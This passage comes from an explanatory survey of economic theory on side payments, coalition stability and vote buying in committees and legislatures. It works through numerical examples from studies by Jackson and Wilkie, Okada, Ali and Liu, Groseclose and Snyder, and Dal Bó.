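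The same temptation can arise in a committee. Suppose x needs everyone's consent and still leaves member 3 worse off by 15 units, but is now worth 20 to each of members 1 and 2. If both join an agreement to compensate member 3, each pays 7.5 and keeps 12.5. If only one joins, that member pays 15 and keeps 5, while the other votes for x and keeps all 20. If neither joins, y stands and both get nothing.

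Each supporter now hopes that the other will pay. If they cannot coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each joins with probability 0.4, so x fails 36% of the time. The agreement was more reliable when x was worth only 10 to each of them, because neither supporter could afford to pay member 3 without the other, and both had to join to get anything.

Adding a third supporter like the other two raises the chance of failure to about 45%. Similarly, Healy (2007) notes that the probability of an efficient outcome in Dixit and Olson's model falls as the group grows. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* reports that Hong and Lim (2016) later found theoretical and experimental support for Dixit and Olson's simulations. It also shows that a scheme that would be efficient if everyone took part can do worse than simple voluntary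 contributions, because people are less likely to join it.

Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. A committee that can tax all its members could stop them from staying out, but the same power let two road users threaten the third.

### When values are private

Members who do take part may misstate what a decision is worth to them. Green and Laffont's impossibility theorem applies to schemes in which honesty is everyone's best strategy whatever the others report. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that, for a buyer and a seller who can each refuse to trade, an impossibility remains even if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average.

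The same problem arises in a committee of two. Suppose x needs the consent of a supporter who gains g and an opponent who loses l. Each member knows only their own amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The members should choose x whenever g is larger than l, but the supporter has a reason to understate g and the opponent to exaggerate l.

A scheme can remove both temptations by charging the supporter the loss that the opponent reports and paying the opponent the gain that the supporter reports. Neither can then get a better price by lying. But if g is 0.7 and l is 0.3, the supporter pays 0.3 and the opponent receives 0.7, which leaves a shortfall of 0.4. The shortfall always equals the entire net gain from choosing x, and it averages 1/6.

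An entrance fee of 1/12 each would cover this on average. But a supporter who gains almost nothing from x and an opponent whose loss is close to 1 would both refuse to pay it, because neither expects to benefit from the scheme. As long as both members are free to refuse, any other scheme that always selects the better alternative and rewards honesty on average will also run a shortfall.

The size of the shortfall depends on what happens after a refusal. *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston 2013) gives a general method for calculating it. For the committee of two, the method gives the following results.

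| If the members fail to agree | Average budget of the scheme |
|---|---|
| y stands | 1/6 short |
| The supporter may impose x by paying compensation of 1/2 | 1/24 short |
| A coin toss decides between x and y | 1/12 left over |

Compensation of 1/2 equals the opponent's average loss, which Segal and Whinston find to be the best price for this kind of right. The coin toss corresponds to an earlier finding by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer that efficient bargaining is possible when the parties' initial rights are more evenly divided. An opponent who can no longer be sure of y gains more from the scheme and would pay at least 3/8 to take part. The supporter may need an extra 1/8 to give up the coin toss, and the remaining 1/4 is more than the missing 1/6.

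The opponent gives up some protection in return. An opponent who would lose 0.9 from x can avoid any loss with a veto, but faces an expected loss of 0.45 under the coin toss if the members fail to agree. When there are more than two parties, Segal and Whinston recommend rights that let the others achieve more without any one member, because this weakens each member's power to hold out.

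## What changes when promises are made separately or in secret?

In the models of Kavner and of Lazrak and Zhang, the members of a coalition can settle their promises together. Often, though, each person decides alone what to promise, and the recipient has no say. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie 2000; journal version 2005) studies this case. Everyone first announces binding payments that depend on what people later do, including what the payer does. Everyone then sees all the promises and chooses an action. The result is often inefficient, even though there are no secrets and contracts cost nothing, so by Coase's reasoning it should be efficient.

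### Promises nobody has to accept

In Jackson and Wilkie's example, A and B can each contribute one unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. Contributing costs 5. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither contributes. One remedy is for each to promise the other 2 units for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel and each has 2. If only B contributes, A gets 4 but owes B 2, which leaves A with the same 2 units as contributing would.

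But A can do better by promising instead to return B's 2 units if A contributes, and to pay B 1.5 if only B contributes. B's offer then gives A no reason to contribute, so A will not contribute, whatever B does. B gets 0.5 from contributing and 0 from not contributing, so B contributes and the payoffs are (2.5, 0.5). A gains 0.5, but the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

Anyone can cancel an offer by promising to return it. Each person can therefore secure at least what they could get if they alone were able to make promises. In this example, that is almost 3, because A needs to pay B only slightly more than 1. A and B cannot both get almost 3, because they can produce at most 4 together, so no pair of promises that leads both to contribute is an equilibrium. No other fixed pair of promises is an equilibrium either, so A and B would have to pick their promises at random.

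Earlier economists were more optimistic about matching offers, such as a donor's promise to double whatever listeners give to a radio station. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the difference to the kinds of promises these economists allowed. People who can promise only to match contributions cannot return an offer or pay for a lopsided outcome. Jackson and Wilkie do not rule out efficiency, and they expect groups in this position to develop other institutions, such as limits on the contracts people may write.

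Promises can also do harm in a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with two drivers heading towards each other. If driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, driver 1 gets 1 and driver 2 gets 2. If only driver 2 swerves, they get 2 and 0 respectively. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. The first outcome has the highest total payoff, and neither driver would gain by changing course alone.

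Now driver 1 promises to pay 20 units to driver 2 if driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. Swerving when driver 2 goes straight would leave driver 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash. Driver 1 is therefore sure to go straight, so driver 2 swerves, and the payoffs are 2 for driver 1 and 0 for driver 2. Driver 1 gains one unit without having to pay the 20, but the total payoff drops from 3 to 2.

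### What a third person adds

Jackson and Wilkie's results are more favourable when there are three or more people, and the example of the drivers shows why. Driver 2 could try to commit to going straight by promising 20 units to driver 1 if driver 2 swerves. This does not work, because driver 1 can promise to give the 20 units back.

If driver 2 promises the 20 units to a bystander instead, driver 1 would have to replace them with their own money. If driver 1 is certain to go straight, driver 2 would get −10 from a crash and −20 from swerving. Driver 1 would have to add at least 10 to make driver 2 swerve, to gain a single unit.

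The same device protects any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody acts at random. Each person promises to pay a large fine, split equally among the others, if they depart from their equilibrium strategy. Anyone who bribes them to do so must cover the fine, but in a group of n people gets back only 1/(n − 1) of it. With two people, the briber recovers the whole fine, so it deters nothing. With three or more, the briber recovers at most half, so a large enough fine makes every bribe unprofitable.

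Both efficient and bad equilibria are therefore safe in a group of three or more. Driver 1 could use the same bystander to commit to going straight, and the drivers would be stuck with payoffs of 2 and 0.

### Promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues look for a remedy that also works for two people. In their scheme, promises build up over several rounds. Each person may promise only a small amount per round for any outcome, and there is another round only if everyone agrees to it.

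In one example, two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if they both choose A, and both lose 2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. With a single round of unlimited promises, player 1 has no reason to offer player 2 more than 1 unit for choosing B. Once player 1 has chosen B, that payment is enough to keep player 2 at B, because player 2 loses 2 with either choice. But player 2 would prefer that both choose A, which would give player 2 a payoff of 0.

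Under the scheme, player 1 promises 1 unit for the outcome where both choose B, and adds another unit in each of the next five rounds. Both then choose B and get 4 and 3. If anyone departs from this schedule, the promises stop and both choose A. The threat remains credible because a player who switches from A to B alone loses 2, and nobody can promise enough in one round to make up for that.

Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some borderline games, this method can reach every efficient division that all players strictly prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof covers only players who deviate alone, so it doesn't rule out deviations by coalitions. The players also still have to settle on one of many possible schedules.

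### Contracts that need a signature

A more direct remedy is to let people refuse a promise. Driver 2 would refuse the 20 units. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) describes in detail the model from *Confining the Coase Theorem*. In that model, people first decide whether to join negotiations. Those who join propose contracts, and each then chooses which to sign. A contract binds only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it has signed.

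Ellingsen and Paltseva's finding that two people reach an efficient result assumes that they don't get stuck on an outcome both would like to change. Without this assumption, a good contract could fail only because each person expects the other not to sign.

Requiring consent also affects who gains. Okada gives the example of a steel mill whose output harms a laundry. At full output, the mill earns 1 and the laundry 0. At half output, the efficient level, they earn 0.75 and 0.5. Separate promises work well here because only the mill has an action to choose. The laundry promises to pay 0.25 for half output, so the mill ends up with 1 and the laundry with 0.25. The laundry, which makes the offer, gets all the gain. If the promise required the mill's consent, Okada would expect them to share the gain equally, leaving the mill with 1.125 and the laundry with 0.125.

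With more than two people, the problem arises in the first stage instead. In another example from Ellingsen and Paltseva, four people each have an amount M to keep or put into a public good, and every unit contributed is worth 0.4 to each of them. If all four sign a contract to contribute everything, each gets 1.6M. If one stays away, the other three can still gain from a contract among themselves.

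| | Each person who signs | Person who stays away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sign | 1.6M | – | 6.4M |
| Three sign | 1.2M | 2.2M | 5.8M |
| Nobody signs | – | M | 4M |

A person gains by staying away as long as the other three go ahead. If a second person stayed away, the contract would fail, because the two remaining contributors would get only 0.8M each and would do better to keep their money. So three people sign and one does not. Ellingsen and Paltseva propose changing what people own. If the group owns an asset collectively, nobody can withhold it by staying out of the negotiations.

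Okada replies that the analysis should not stop once three have signed. All four could still share the missing 0.6M, which would leave, for instance, the latecomer with 2.35M and each of the others with 1.35M. He models negotiations in which latecomers can join in any round and the existing contract stays in force until everyone involved agrees on a new one. If the risk of a breakdown between rounds is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. Under a further condition on what larger groups can achieve, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on who has joined and on the contract in force.

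The 2.35M is a stronger reason to stay away only if the other three will contribute without the fourth person. They can instead hold their money back until the fourth joins. Everyone then bargains from M and gets 1.6M, which is better for the three than 1.35M. Holding back makes sense only if they are confident that there will be another round. If the group has to decide by Friday, the three may well go ahead without the fourth.

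### What outsiders do when a coalition deviates

Whether a coalition gains by breaking an agreement depends on how everyone else reacts, and models differ in the reaction they assume. For example, in the committee of three under unanimity, with payoffs (2.5, 2.5, 15), member 1 might cancel the promise of 7.5 units to member 3.

If outsiders choose their votes again, as they do in the main models of Kavner and of Lazrak and Zhang, member 3 switches to y and member 1 gets nothing. If outsiders keep their votes, x still passes and the payoffs are (10, 2.5, 7.5), so member 1 profits by 7.5 from the same move. Member 2's promise stands in both cases.

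A third possibility is that outsiders stop paying anyone who takes part in a deviation. A coalition that moves the group to another alternative then cannot collect the money an outsider had promised for that alternative. This makes deviating less attractive to people who receive money, but not to people who only pay.

An auction shows how much this asymmetry matters. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (Brânzei, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2024) studies sales of identical units, such as emission permits, in which all winners pay the highest losing bid. There are more bidders than units, and every bidder wants all the units. Bidders can pay each other, for example to keep bids low, and a coalition can change its own bids and payments while outsiders keep theirs the same.

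A single unit is worth 10 to one bidder and 6 to another. If they bid these amounts, the first wins, pays the other's bid of 6 and makes a profit of 4. If the first instead pays the second 1 to bid nothing, the price falls to zero and their profits are 9 and 1. But the first bidder can stop paying and keep all 10, because the second could win only by bidding more than 10 and paying 10 for something worth 6 to them.

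The proof of the general theorem follows the same steps. In every outcome that is stable against coalitions, the units go to the bidders who value them most, the price is zero and nobody pays anybody. If the price were positive, the winners could pay the losers to bid less. Once the price is zero, the winners can withdraw those payments. The result in the example would be the same if outsiders stopped paying deviators, because the first bidder would lose nothing under that rule.

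Without payments between bidders, the price is still zero, but the wrong bidders may win. The second bidder could bid 12 while the first bids nothing, and no change would suit them both. With payments, the first bidder can offer the second 7 to take over the unit. Payments therefore improve the allocation, after which no more are made. Brânzei and colleagues report that bidders for fishing quotas in the Faroe Islands, even inexperienced ones, kept prices at zero. If winners instead pay the lowest winning bid, no equilibrium has a price of zero.

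### When votes stay fixed

The first bidder can safely stop paying because the second gains nothing by raising the bid again. But a voter who loses a promised payment can usually gain by changing sides. A two-member example from Kavner shows how stability can fail if coalitions nevertheless expect outsiders to keep their votes.

In the example, a plan needs both members' votes.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total |
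|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The default | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Member 1 can promise member 2 anything from 1 to 3 units for supporting the plan, and both vote for it. Taking member 2's vote as fixed, member 1 then cancels the promise and keeps all 3 units. Member 2 now gets nothing from the plan and therefore votes for the default, which gives 1 unit. This returns them to where they started, and both can gain from a new promise.

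No other arrangement is stable either. If the default stands, the two members can both gain by moving to the plan and sharing the extra 2 units. If the plan wins and member 2 has less than 1, member 2 can veto it. If member 2 has 1 or more, some of that must be a payment from member 1, who can stop paying. When outsiders vote again, however, a payment of exactly 1 is stable, as in Kavner's main model.

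Fixed votes describe a committee where payers can still back out after the votes are in, while fresh votes describe one where they cannot.

### Promises without a named recipient

In Kavner's second variant, members promise to pay into a pool if a certain alternative wins, without naming who should get the money. Suppose three members must agree on a plan that is worth 1, 1 and 3.5 to them, while the default is worth 1, 2 and 1. Member 1 has promised one unit if the default wins, and member 3 is paying member 2 for the plan.

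| | Payoffs from the plan | Payoffs from the default | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1's unit goes to member 3 | (1, 2, 2.5) | (0, 2, 2) | plan |
| The unit goes to member 2 instead | (1, 2, 2.5) | (0, 3, 1) | default |
| Member 3 pays member 2 2.5 instead of 1 | (1, 3.5, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | plan |
| Member 1's unit goes back to member 3 | (1, 3.5, 1) | (0, 2, 2) | default |

Member 3 then cuts the payment for the plan back to 1, and the cycle begins again.

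If the unit is redirected to member 2, the default wins and member 1 ends up with 0 instead of 1. If the promise had named member 3, only member 1 could have redirected it, and member 1 would have refused. With a pool, member 1 still pays the same amount for the default, so in the model the others do not need member 1's agreement.

Kavner concludes that a committee with anonymous promises may have no stable agreement, but the cycle shows only that these four arrangements upset one another. Suppose nobody has promised anything for the default and member 3 pays member 2 one unit for the plan, which makes the payoffs (1, 2, 2.5). There is no money behind the default to redirect, nobody can afford to add any, and member 2 would veto the plan if the payment fell. This arrangement appears to be stable even with anonymous promises. The example is still a good reason to record who is to receive a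 payment as well as who makes it.

### Future rounds as a deterrent

When the same people decide repeatedly, they can also punish a deviation in later rounds. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) work out when such punishment is enough to deter a coalition from deviating.

The first example has no payments. Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. Each values living alone at 1. Ann gets 3 from living with Bella and 2 from living with Carol, Bella gets 3 with Carol and 2 with Ann, and Carol gets 3 with Ann and 2 with Bella. No pair is stable in a single month. If Ann and Bella share, for instance, Bella and Carol would both rather live together.

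Now suppose everyone expects that if Bella leaves Ann for Carol, Ann and Carol will share from the following month on. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 after that, instead of 2 every month. Write δ for the weight she puts on the future, and 1 − δ for the weight on the current month. She stays with Ann if

3(1 − δ) + 1δ ≤ 2,

which holds when δ is at least ½. Carol would gain from the move, both now and later, but she cannot make it without Bella.

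The punishment must also be believable. Once Ann and Carol share, Ann would rather share with Bella. She stays because, if she left, Bella and Carol would then share and she would be on her own. In general, Ali and Liu call a plan a perfect coalitional equilibrium if it specifies what the group will do after every possible history and no coalition ever gains by departing from it.

The main principle is that a coalition can withstand punishment only if its members' interests are closely aligned. If those interests differ at all, the plan can split the coalition by singling out one member. If people are also patient enough, a plan can support almost any feasible payoffs that give each person more than they could secure alone.

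Punishing everybody equally therefore also tends to fail. Two firms that fix prices may threaten each other with an endless price war, which deters each from cheating alone. But once the war starts, both firms would gain by ending it together, so a coalition of the two would not carry out the threat.

### Payments in the open and in secret

With side payments, a coalition partner who gains can compensate one who faces punishment. Ali and Liu show that whether this holds the coalition together depends on whether the rest of the group can see the payments.

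Suppose the committee of three chooses x or y by majority rule in every round, and members 1 and 2 regularly choose x and pay member 3 two units each, giving payoffs of (8, 8, 4). Members 2 and 3 could choose y and have 15 units between them instead of 12. However they divide the extra 3 units, at least one of them gains no more than 1.5. If everyone can see the payments, the plan can include a punishment for that person. Losing 3 units in every later round is enough to deter them if 1.5(1 − δ) ≤ 3δ, which holds when the discount factor δ is at least ⅓. The committee would still need further punishments to make this one believable.

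If the payment is secret, the others see that members 2 and 3 chose y but do not know who gained less. The plan can punish the pair only by lowering their joint payoff, and there is a limit to that. Let m be the lowest average total per round that the plan ever leaves them. If m is below 15, they can respond at that point by choosing y once, after which they still get at least m. This gives them

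15(1 − δ) + δm,

which is more than m. They can then share the gain in secret so that both are better off. The plan therefore holds only if it always leaves them at least 15, however patient they are.

The same reasoning gives members 1 and 3 at least 15 and members 1 and 2 at least 20. These are the conditions for the core of a single vote, and no division of 20 units meets them. So repeating the vote does not stabilise this committee when payments are secret. Lazrak and Zhang relied on norms of cooperation to make legislators keep their promises. If members can pay one another without the others noticing, legislators have much less information with which to enforce such norms.

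Ali and Liu apply their results to a labour market in which firms and workers deal with each other repeatedly. A wide range of wages is sustainable if everyone can see past wages, but if only the employer and the employee know the wage, the sustainable payoffs shrink to the core of the one-period market. Public wages help workers resist competition that would bid their wages down when workers are plentiful, and help firms hold wages down together when workers are scarce.

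They also consider repeated negotiations in which some players have a veto. In a single round, the core gives these players everything. Over many rounds, the group can sustain a more equal division by basing its behaviour on what happened in earlier rounds, but secret side payments undermine this arrangement too.

All this assumes that a coalition can agree on what to do today but cannot change what everyone expects to happen later. If a group can agree after a deviation not to punish it, the threat of punishment may no longer deter anyone.

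## What does it cost an outsider to secure a decision?

An outsider with money can sometimes settle a dispute that a committee cannot settle by itself. The committee of three was 5 units short of a stable division. A foundation that favours x could supply those 5 units by promising them to member 3 if x wins.

### The cost of stability

Bachrach and colleagues call the smallest subsidy that makes the core non-empty the cost of stability. In the committee, it is 25 − 20 = 5. In a stable division of 25, every pair gets exactly what it could secure by itself, so (10, 10, 5) is the only stable division and the whole subsidy goes to member 3.

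Bachrach and colleagues define the subsidy as a payment that the group receives only if no coalition breaks away. A committee's benefactor also has to name the recipient. If the foundation let the committee divide the 5 units by majority vote, members 1 and 2 could take 2.5 each. Member 3 would then have no share to lose by buying one of their votes for y.

The foundation needs to pay only half of what members 1 and 2 had to pay to protect x with their own binding promises. Every unit they paid also made them cheaper to buy off, but when the foundation pays, they each keep their full 10 units.

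If the foundation favoured y instead, the members would still need 25 units to be safe from every pair. Since y provides only 15, the subsidy would be 10. The required total is the same for every alternative, so the welfare-maximising one needs the smallest subsidy. An outsider who prefers another alternative can still protect it by paying the difference between the required total and what that alternative provides.

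In large groups the subsidy can exceed everything the group produces. Bachrach and colleagues show that if coalitions never lose by merging, the cost of stability is at most (√n − 1) · v(N), and that some games come close to this limit. For 100 members, the limit is nine times v(N), the worth of the whole group.

An outsider with authority but no money could fine members who break away. At the nucleolus, (25/3, 25/3, 10/3), each pair gets 10/3 less than it could by leaving, so a fine of 5/3 per person would deter every pair, and nobody would have to pay it. Adding 5/3 to each payoff gives (10, 10, 5) again. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, prove that whenever the core is empty, the necessary subsidy equals the number of members times the smallest fine per person that prevents members from leaving.

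Researchers still use the idea outside politics. *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (2025) estimates how much a local government might have to pay farmers to keep them sharing transport. It also calculates the cost of a weaker standard of stability, which requires only that no single member and no group of all but one has a reason to leave. In a committee of three, the weaker standard would cost just as much, because single members and pairs are the only groups that could leave.

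### When a rival can pay too

Groseclose and Snyder's *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) models two outsiders who want opposite decisions. The first offers members money for their votes. The second sees these offers and can make its own, and then the members vote. Each payment depends only on how the member votes, so the buyer owes it even if the other side wins.

Suppose nine members decide an issue by majority and do not care about the outcome. The first buyer's rival needs five votes and is willing to spend up to W. Members who have no offer from the first buyer will side with the rival for almost nothing.

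| Members the first buyer pays | Paid members the rival must win over | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | W | 5W |
| 6 | 2 | W/2 | 3W |
| 7 | 3 | W/3 | 2.33W |
| 8 | 4 | W/4 | 2W |
| 9 | 5 | W/5 | 1.8W |

If the first buyer pays only five of the nine members, the rival can win by taking any one of them, so each must receive the full W, for a total of 5W. If the buyer pays all nine, the rival has to win over five, so W/5 each is enough and the total falls by almost two thirds, to 1.8W.

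The advantage shrinks if members dislike voting for the first buyer. Suppose each of the nine wants an amount c just to overcome this reluctance. Paying m members then costs

m · (c + W/(m − 4)).

Paying five members costs 5c + 5W, and paying six costs 6c + 3W. A bare majority of five is therefore cheaper than six only if c is more than 2W. Paying all nine is cheapest if c is less than W/5. Groseclose and Snyder expected bare majorities to be rare.

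*Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) used a counterexample to point out a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's general condition for a bare majority, and gave exact conditions for the smallest and largest coalitions. Groseclose and Snyder's reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), accepted the counterexample and showed that the original condition holds if the winning buyer does not bribe every member of the coalition.

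In the committee of three, the best strategy depends on the rival's budget. Suppose a friend of x moves first and members care about how they vote. Members 1 and 2 want at least 10 to vote for y, and member 3 wants at least 15 to vote for x. An opponent of x who can spend 10 or less cannot change the result. If the opponent has 12, the friend can pay each of x's two supporters 2, which raises the price of their votes to 12 and costs 4 in total.

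Once the opponent has more than 30, paying member 3 as well is cheaper than paying only members 1 and 2. If the opponent has 40, keeping only members 1 and 2 would take 30 each, or 60 in total. Paying 10 each to members 1 and 2 and 35 to member 3 takes only 55, and each vote then costs the opponent 20, so any two cost 40.

Moving last is a considerable advantage. With the same nine indifferent members, suppose the first buyer would gain 15 from winning and the rival 10. Since only the buyers care about the issue, the first buyer's alternative is the efficient one. But protecting it costs 1.8 × 10 = 18, so the first buyer gives up and the rival wins for almost nothing. The efficient alternative would win if its supporter moved second, or moved first with at least 1.8 times as much to spend as the rival.

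### The minimum-payment problem

The benevolent outsider and the first vote buyer have nearly the same problem. The outsider looks for the smallest total a₁ + … + aₙ such that

Σ aᵢ (over the members i of S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The vote buyer, facing indifferent members, looks for the smallest total t₁ + … + tₙ, with no negative payments, such that

Σ tᵢ (over the members i of S) ≥ W for every blocking coalition S.

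The benefactor and the vote buyer must both give every coalition that could overturn the decision at least as much as it could get by doing so. With the benefactor, a coalition could get its worth v(S), and with the vote buyer, it could get the rival's money. The benefactor pays only the part of the total that exceeds v(N), because what the members already have counts toward it, while the vote buyer has to pay the whole amount.

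When nine people divide a sum W by majority vote, both calculations give 1.8W as the total needed to make the decision stable against coalitions. A benefactor adds 0.8W to the W the members already have, while a vote buyer who faces a rival with W pays the full 1.8W.

The timetable that Serrano used to explain balancedness gives the same figure. Nine members with one unit of time each can fill 9/5 = 1.8 coalitions of five. More generally, the smallest sufficient payment is W times the largest number of blocking coalitions that the members could fill in this way. Daniel Diermeier and Roger Myerson named this number the hurdle factor. If a proposal needs κ of n votes, a blocking coalition has n − κ + 1 members and the hurdle factor is

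n / (n − κ + 1).

The factor is 1.5 for a committee of three that decides by majority, and it approaches 2 in large majority-rule committees. Under unanimity it is n, because the rival needs only one member and the first buyer must therefore pay every member W. For a first buyer trying to defeat the proposal, the factor is n/κ, which is 1 under unanimity. The veto, which protected the promises members made to each other, therefore makes it very expensive for an outsider to pass a proposal against opposition and fairly cheap to stop one.

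Le Breton and colleagues calculate this cost for the United Nations Security Council, without claiming that its votes are for sale. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A rival can therefore block it by winning over one permanent member or seven of the other ten. To prevent this, a buyer who wants the resolution to pass must pay W to each permanent member and W/7 to each of the others, about 6.43W in total. A buyer who wants to block the resolution and moves first can pay W/5 to each permanent member and nothing to anyone else, for a total of W.

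If a resolution instead needed nine votes, including at least three from permanent members, blocking it would cost 1.67W, as Le Breton and colleagues calculate. Passing it would then cost about 3.10W, since the buyer could pay each permanent member W/3 instead of W.

These sums assume that the buyer can divide the money as finely as needed. If the rival has a single favour to give, such as one ambassadorship, and the buyer can offer only favours of the same size, the buyer needs five of them to secure a committee of nine. With only four, five members would be left without a favour, and the rival could form a majority by giving one to any of them and nothing to the other four.

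The links with cooperative theory predate Groseclose and Snyder's article. Le Breton and colleagues credit Peyton Young, who studied a similar contest in the 1970s, with discovering that the least core and the nucleolus predict who gets the money. The least core contains the divisions that minimise the worst-off coalition's shortfall. A buyer can apply it to blocking coalitions to spread a given sum so that the cheapest blocking coalition is as expensive as possible for the rival. Kaneko and Wooders doubted that members would care about minimising a coalition's shortfall, but a vote buyer has an obvious reason to do so. The resulting prices bear little relation to the standard indices of voting power.

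Computer scientists often start from known prices instead. *Coalition Tactics* (2026) examines whether a manipulator with a fixed budget can achieve an aim in a parliamentary election by changing voters' rankings of the parties, given the cost of changing each voter's ranking. This shows what a briber can afford, but rankings alone are not enough to determine which result has the greatest total value.

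### When members care about the result

Le Breton and colleagues assume in their own model that members care about the decision itself and all favour an efficient reform. Suppose the reform is worth 10 to its supporter outside a committee of three and its defeat is worth 8 to a rival. If the members were indifferent, the supporter would need to pay 1.5 × 8 = 12 and would lose. If each member loses one third of a unit for every unit of welfare that the decision destroys, the supporter needs to pay only 10 and the reform passes.

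The rival can avoid paying for these preferences by buying three votes against the reform instead of two. With two, each vote is decisive, so the rival must compensate both members for the reform's defeat. With three, no member can save the reform alone, so the rival only has to match the supporter's payments. To deter this, the supporter must spend at least 8 in total, however much the members want the reform.

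### Paying only for decisive votes

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how a buyer without a rival can use the same weakness to win for almost nothing, provided the buyer can reward decisive votes differently from others.

In the example from Dal Bó's 2004 working paper, three neighbours vote on whether to sell a green area to a developer at a very low price. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour 10. The developer promises each of them one cent for a "yes" vote, plus 10 if that vote is decisive. The following table shows one neighbour's payoff for each number of "yes" votes from the other two.

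| This neighbour's vote | No other "yes" | One other "yes" | Two other "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| "Yes", without the offer | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| "Yes", with the offer | 0.01 | 0.01 | −9.99 |

The offer makes voting "yes" better by one cent in every column. All three neighbours therefore vote "yes", no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays three cents for a decision that costs them 30. The offer would be worth making even if the developer gained only 1 from the sale.

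The neighbours cannot solve the problem by talking it over. Even if all of them promise to vote "no", each still gains a cent by voting "yes".

Member 3 could use this method in the committee of three. When member 3 offered one unit for each vote for y, members 1 and 2 could ignore the offer as long as each trusted the other to vote for x. Suppose member 3 also promises 10 more units for a vote for y that proves decisive. If member 2 votes for x, member 1 gets 11 by voting for y and 10 by voting for x. If member 2 votes for y, member 1 gets 1 by voting for y and 0 by voting for x. The same holds for member 2, so both vote for y. Neither vote is then decisive, so member 3 pays each of them only one unit. The payoffs are (1, 1, 13), although x is worth 5 more in total.

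Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, found that rational legislators may accept bribes smaller than the costs they themselves suffer. They suggested this is one reason legislators allow the authorities to enforce laws against bribery, since a ban protects legislators from bribes that leave them all worse off.

### What makes decisive votes expensive

Dal Bó's method fails under unanimity because every "yes" vote is then decisive. The developer has to pay each of the three neighbours 10, so a sale that does more harm than good no longer goes through.

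The method also requires offers that depend on how everyone votes. Dal Bó shows that a developer who can pay only for a "yes" vote, or only if the sale is approved, needs about 20 to be sure of winning, enough to compensate two of the three neighbours. A developer who gains 25 would still buy a decision that costs the neighbours 30.

People may also suffer from voting the wrong way, whatever the result. For example, a legislator may lose support at home after a recorded vote for an unpopular bill. If a "yes" vote costs each member an additional amount f, the buyer's cheapest strategy costs the smaller of

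3f and 2(10 + f).

The first sum compensates three members for their embarrassment, so that none of them is decisive. The second compensates two members in full. The decision costs 12 when f = 4 and 80 when f = 30.

An open vote lets a buyer check who was decisive, but it also lets constituents punish their representatives. A secret vote may prevent both, leaving the buyer to pay 20. In this example, open voting protects better if f is more than 6.67. Dal Bó concludes that voting should be secret in general elections but that open voting may be better in legislatures.

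Before the buyer arrives, members could also sign a contract under which anyone who votes "yes" pays a large penalty to those who vote "no". Dal Bó sees political parties as one way of enforcing such agreements. Where members cannot write contracts, letting them change the voting rule after they hear the offers helps. If any one neighbour can demand unanimity, a harmful sale cannot pass. But if the change itself needs unanimous support, the buyer only has to pay one neighbour 10 in compensation for blocking it.

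Finally, the neighbours must believe that the developer would pay 10 for a decisive vote. The promise costs nothing if it works, but only someone with enough money and a reputation for keeping promises can make it convincingly. The developer could also no longer win so cheaply if a second buyer competed for votes, although Dal Bó notes that even a small cost of entering the contest may keep others out.

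### Rivals who keep bidding

Groseclose and Snyder let each buyer move only once. In two articles from 2008 and 2009, Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky let both buyers keep raising their offers in turn, which removes the advantage of moving last.

Le Breton and colleagues summarise the results for legislatures. If the buyers have fixed budgets, each side's strength is its budget plus half the total value that members attach to voting for it, and the stronger side wins. A buyer with 3 units less than its rival still wins if the members' total value for its side is more than 6 units higher. If the buyers can spend up to what the decision is worth to them, the result depends on how much each buyer values the decision and on the preferences of a group of members near the median.

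In both cases, the efficient alternative can lose. A rich buyer may want a decision that harms the members more than it benefits the buyer. With unlimited budgets, members far from the median may have a great deal at stake but little influence on the result.

The timing of payments also matters. In a large election where voters place little value on their own votes, the party with the larger budget wins if it can buy votes with up-front payments. It spends almost nothing, because the poorer party would lose any money it spent competing.

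Unlike cash payments, campaign promises have to be paid only if the party that makes them wins. Because a losing party pays nothing, the weaker party can keep bidding, and the winner has to promise substantial sums. Chen and Zápal (2021) report in *Sequential Vote Buying* that the winner promises this money only to weakly opposed voters, and only to as many as it needs for a majority. Promises may therefore give voters much more than cash payments do, without making the efficient alternative certain to win.

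Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky found a more favourable result when the buyers raise their budgets from donations. If the whole population takes part in the donation game, the budgets reflect what people want and the outcome is efficient. The outcome then depends on the voters' interests instead of the buyers', but everybody with something at stake must contribute.

### Buying one vote at a time

A single buyer can also play members off against each other by approaching them one at a time. In Chen and Zápal's example, President Lyndon Johnson won Republican congressman Charles Halleck's support for the Civil Rights Act by offering a NASA research facility at Purdue University.

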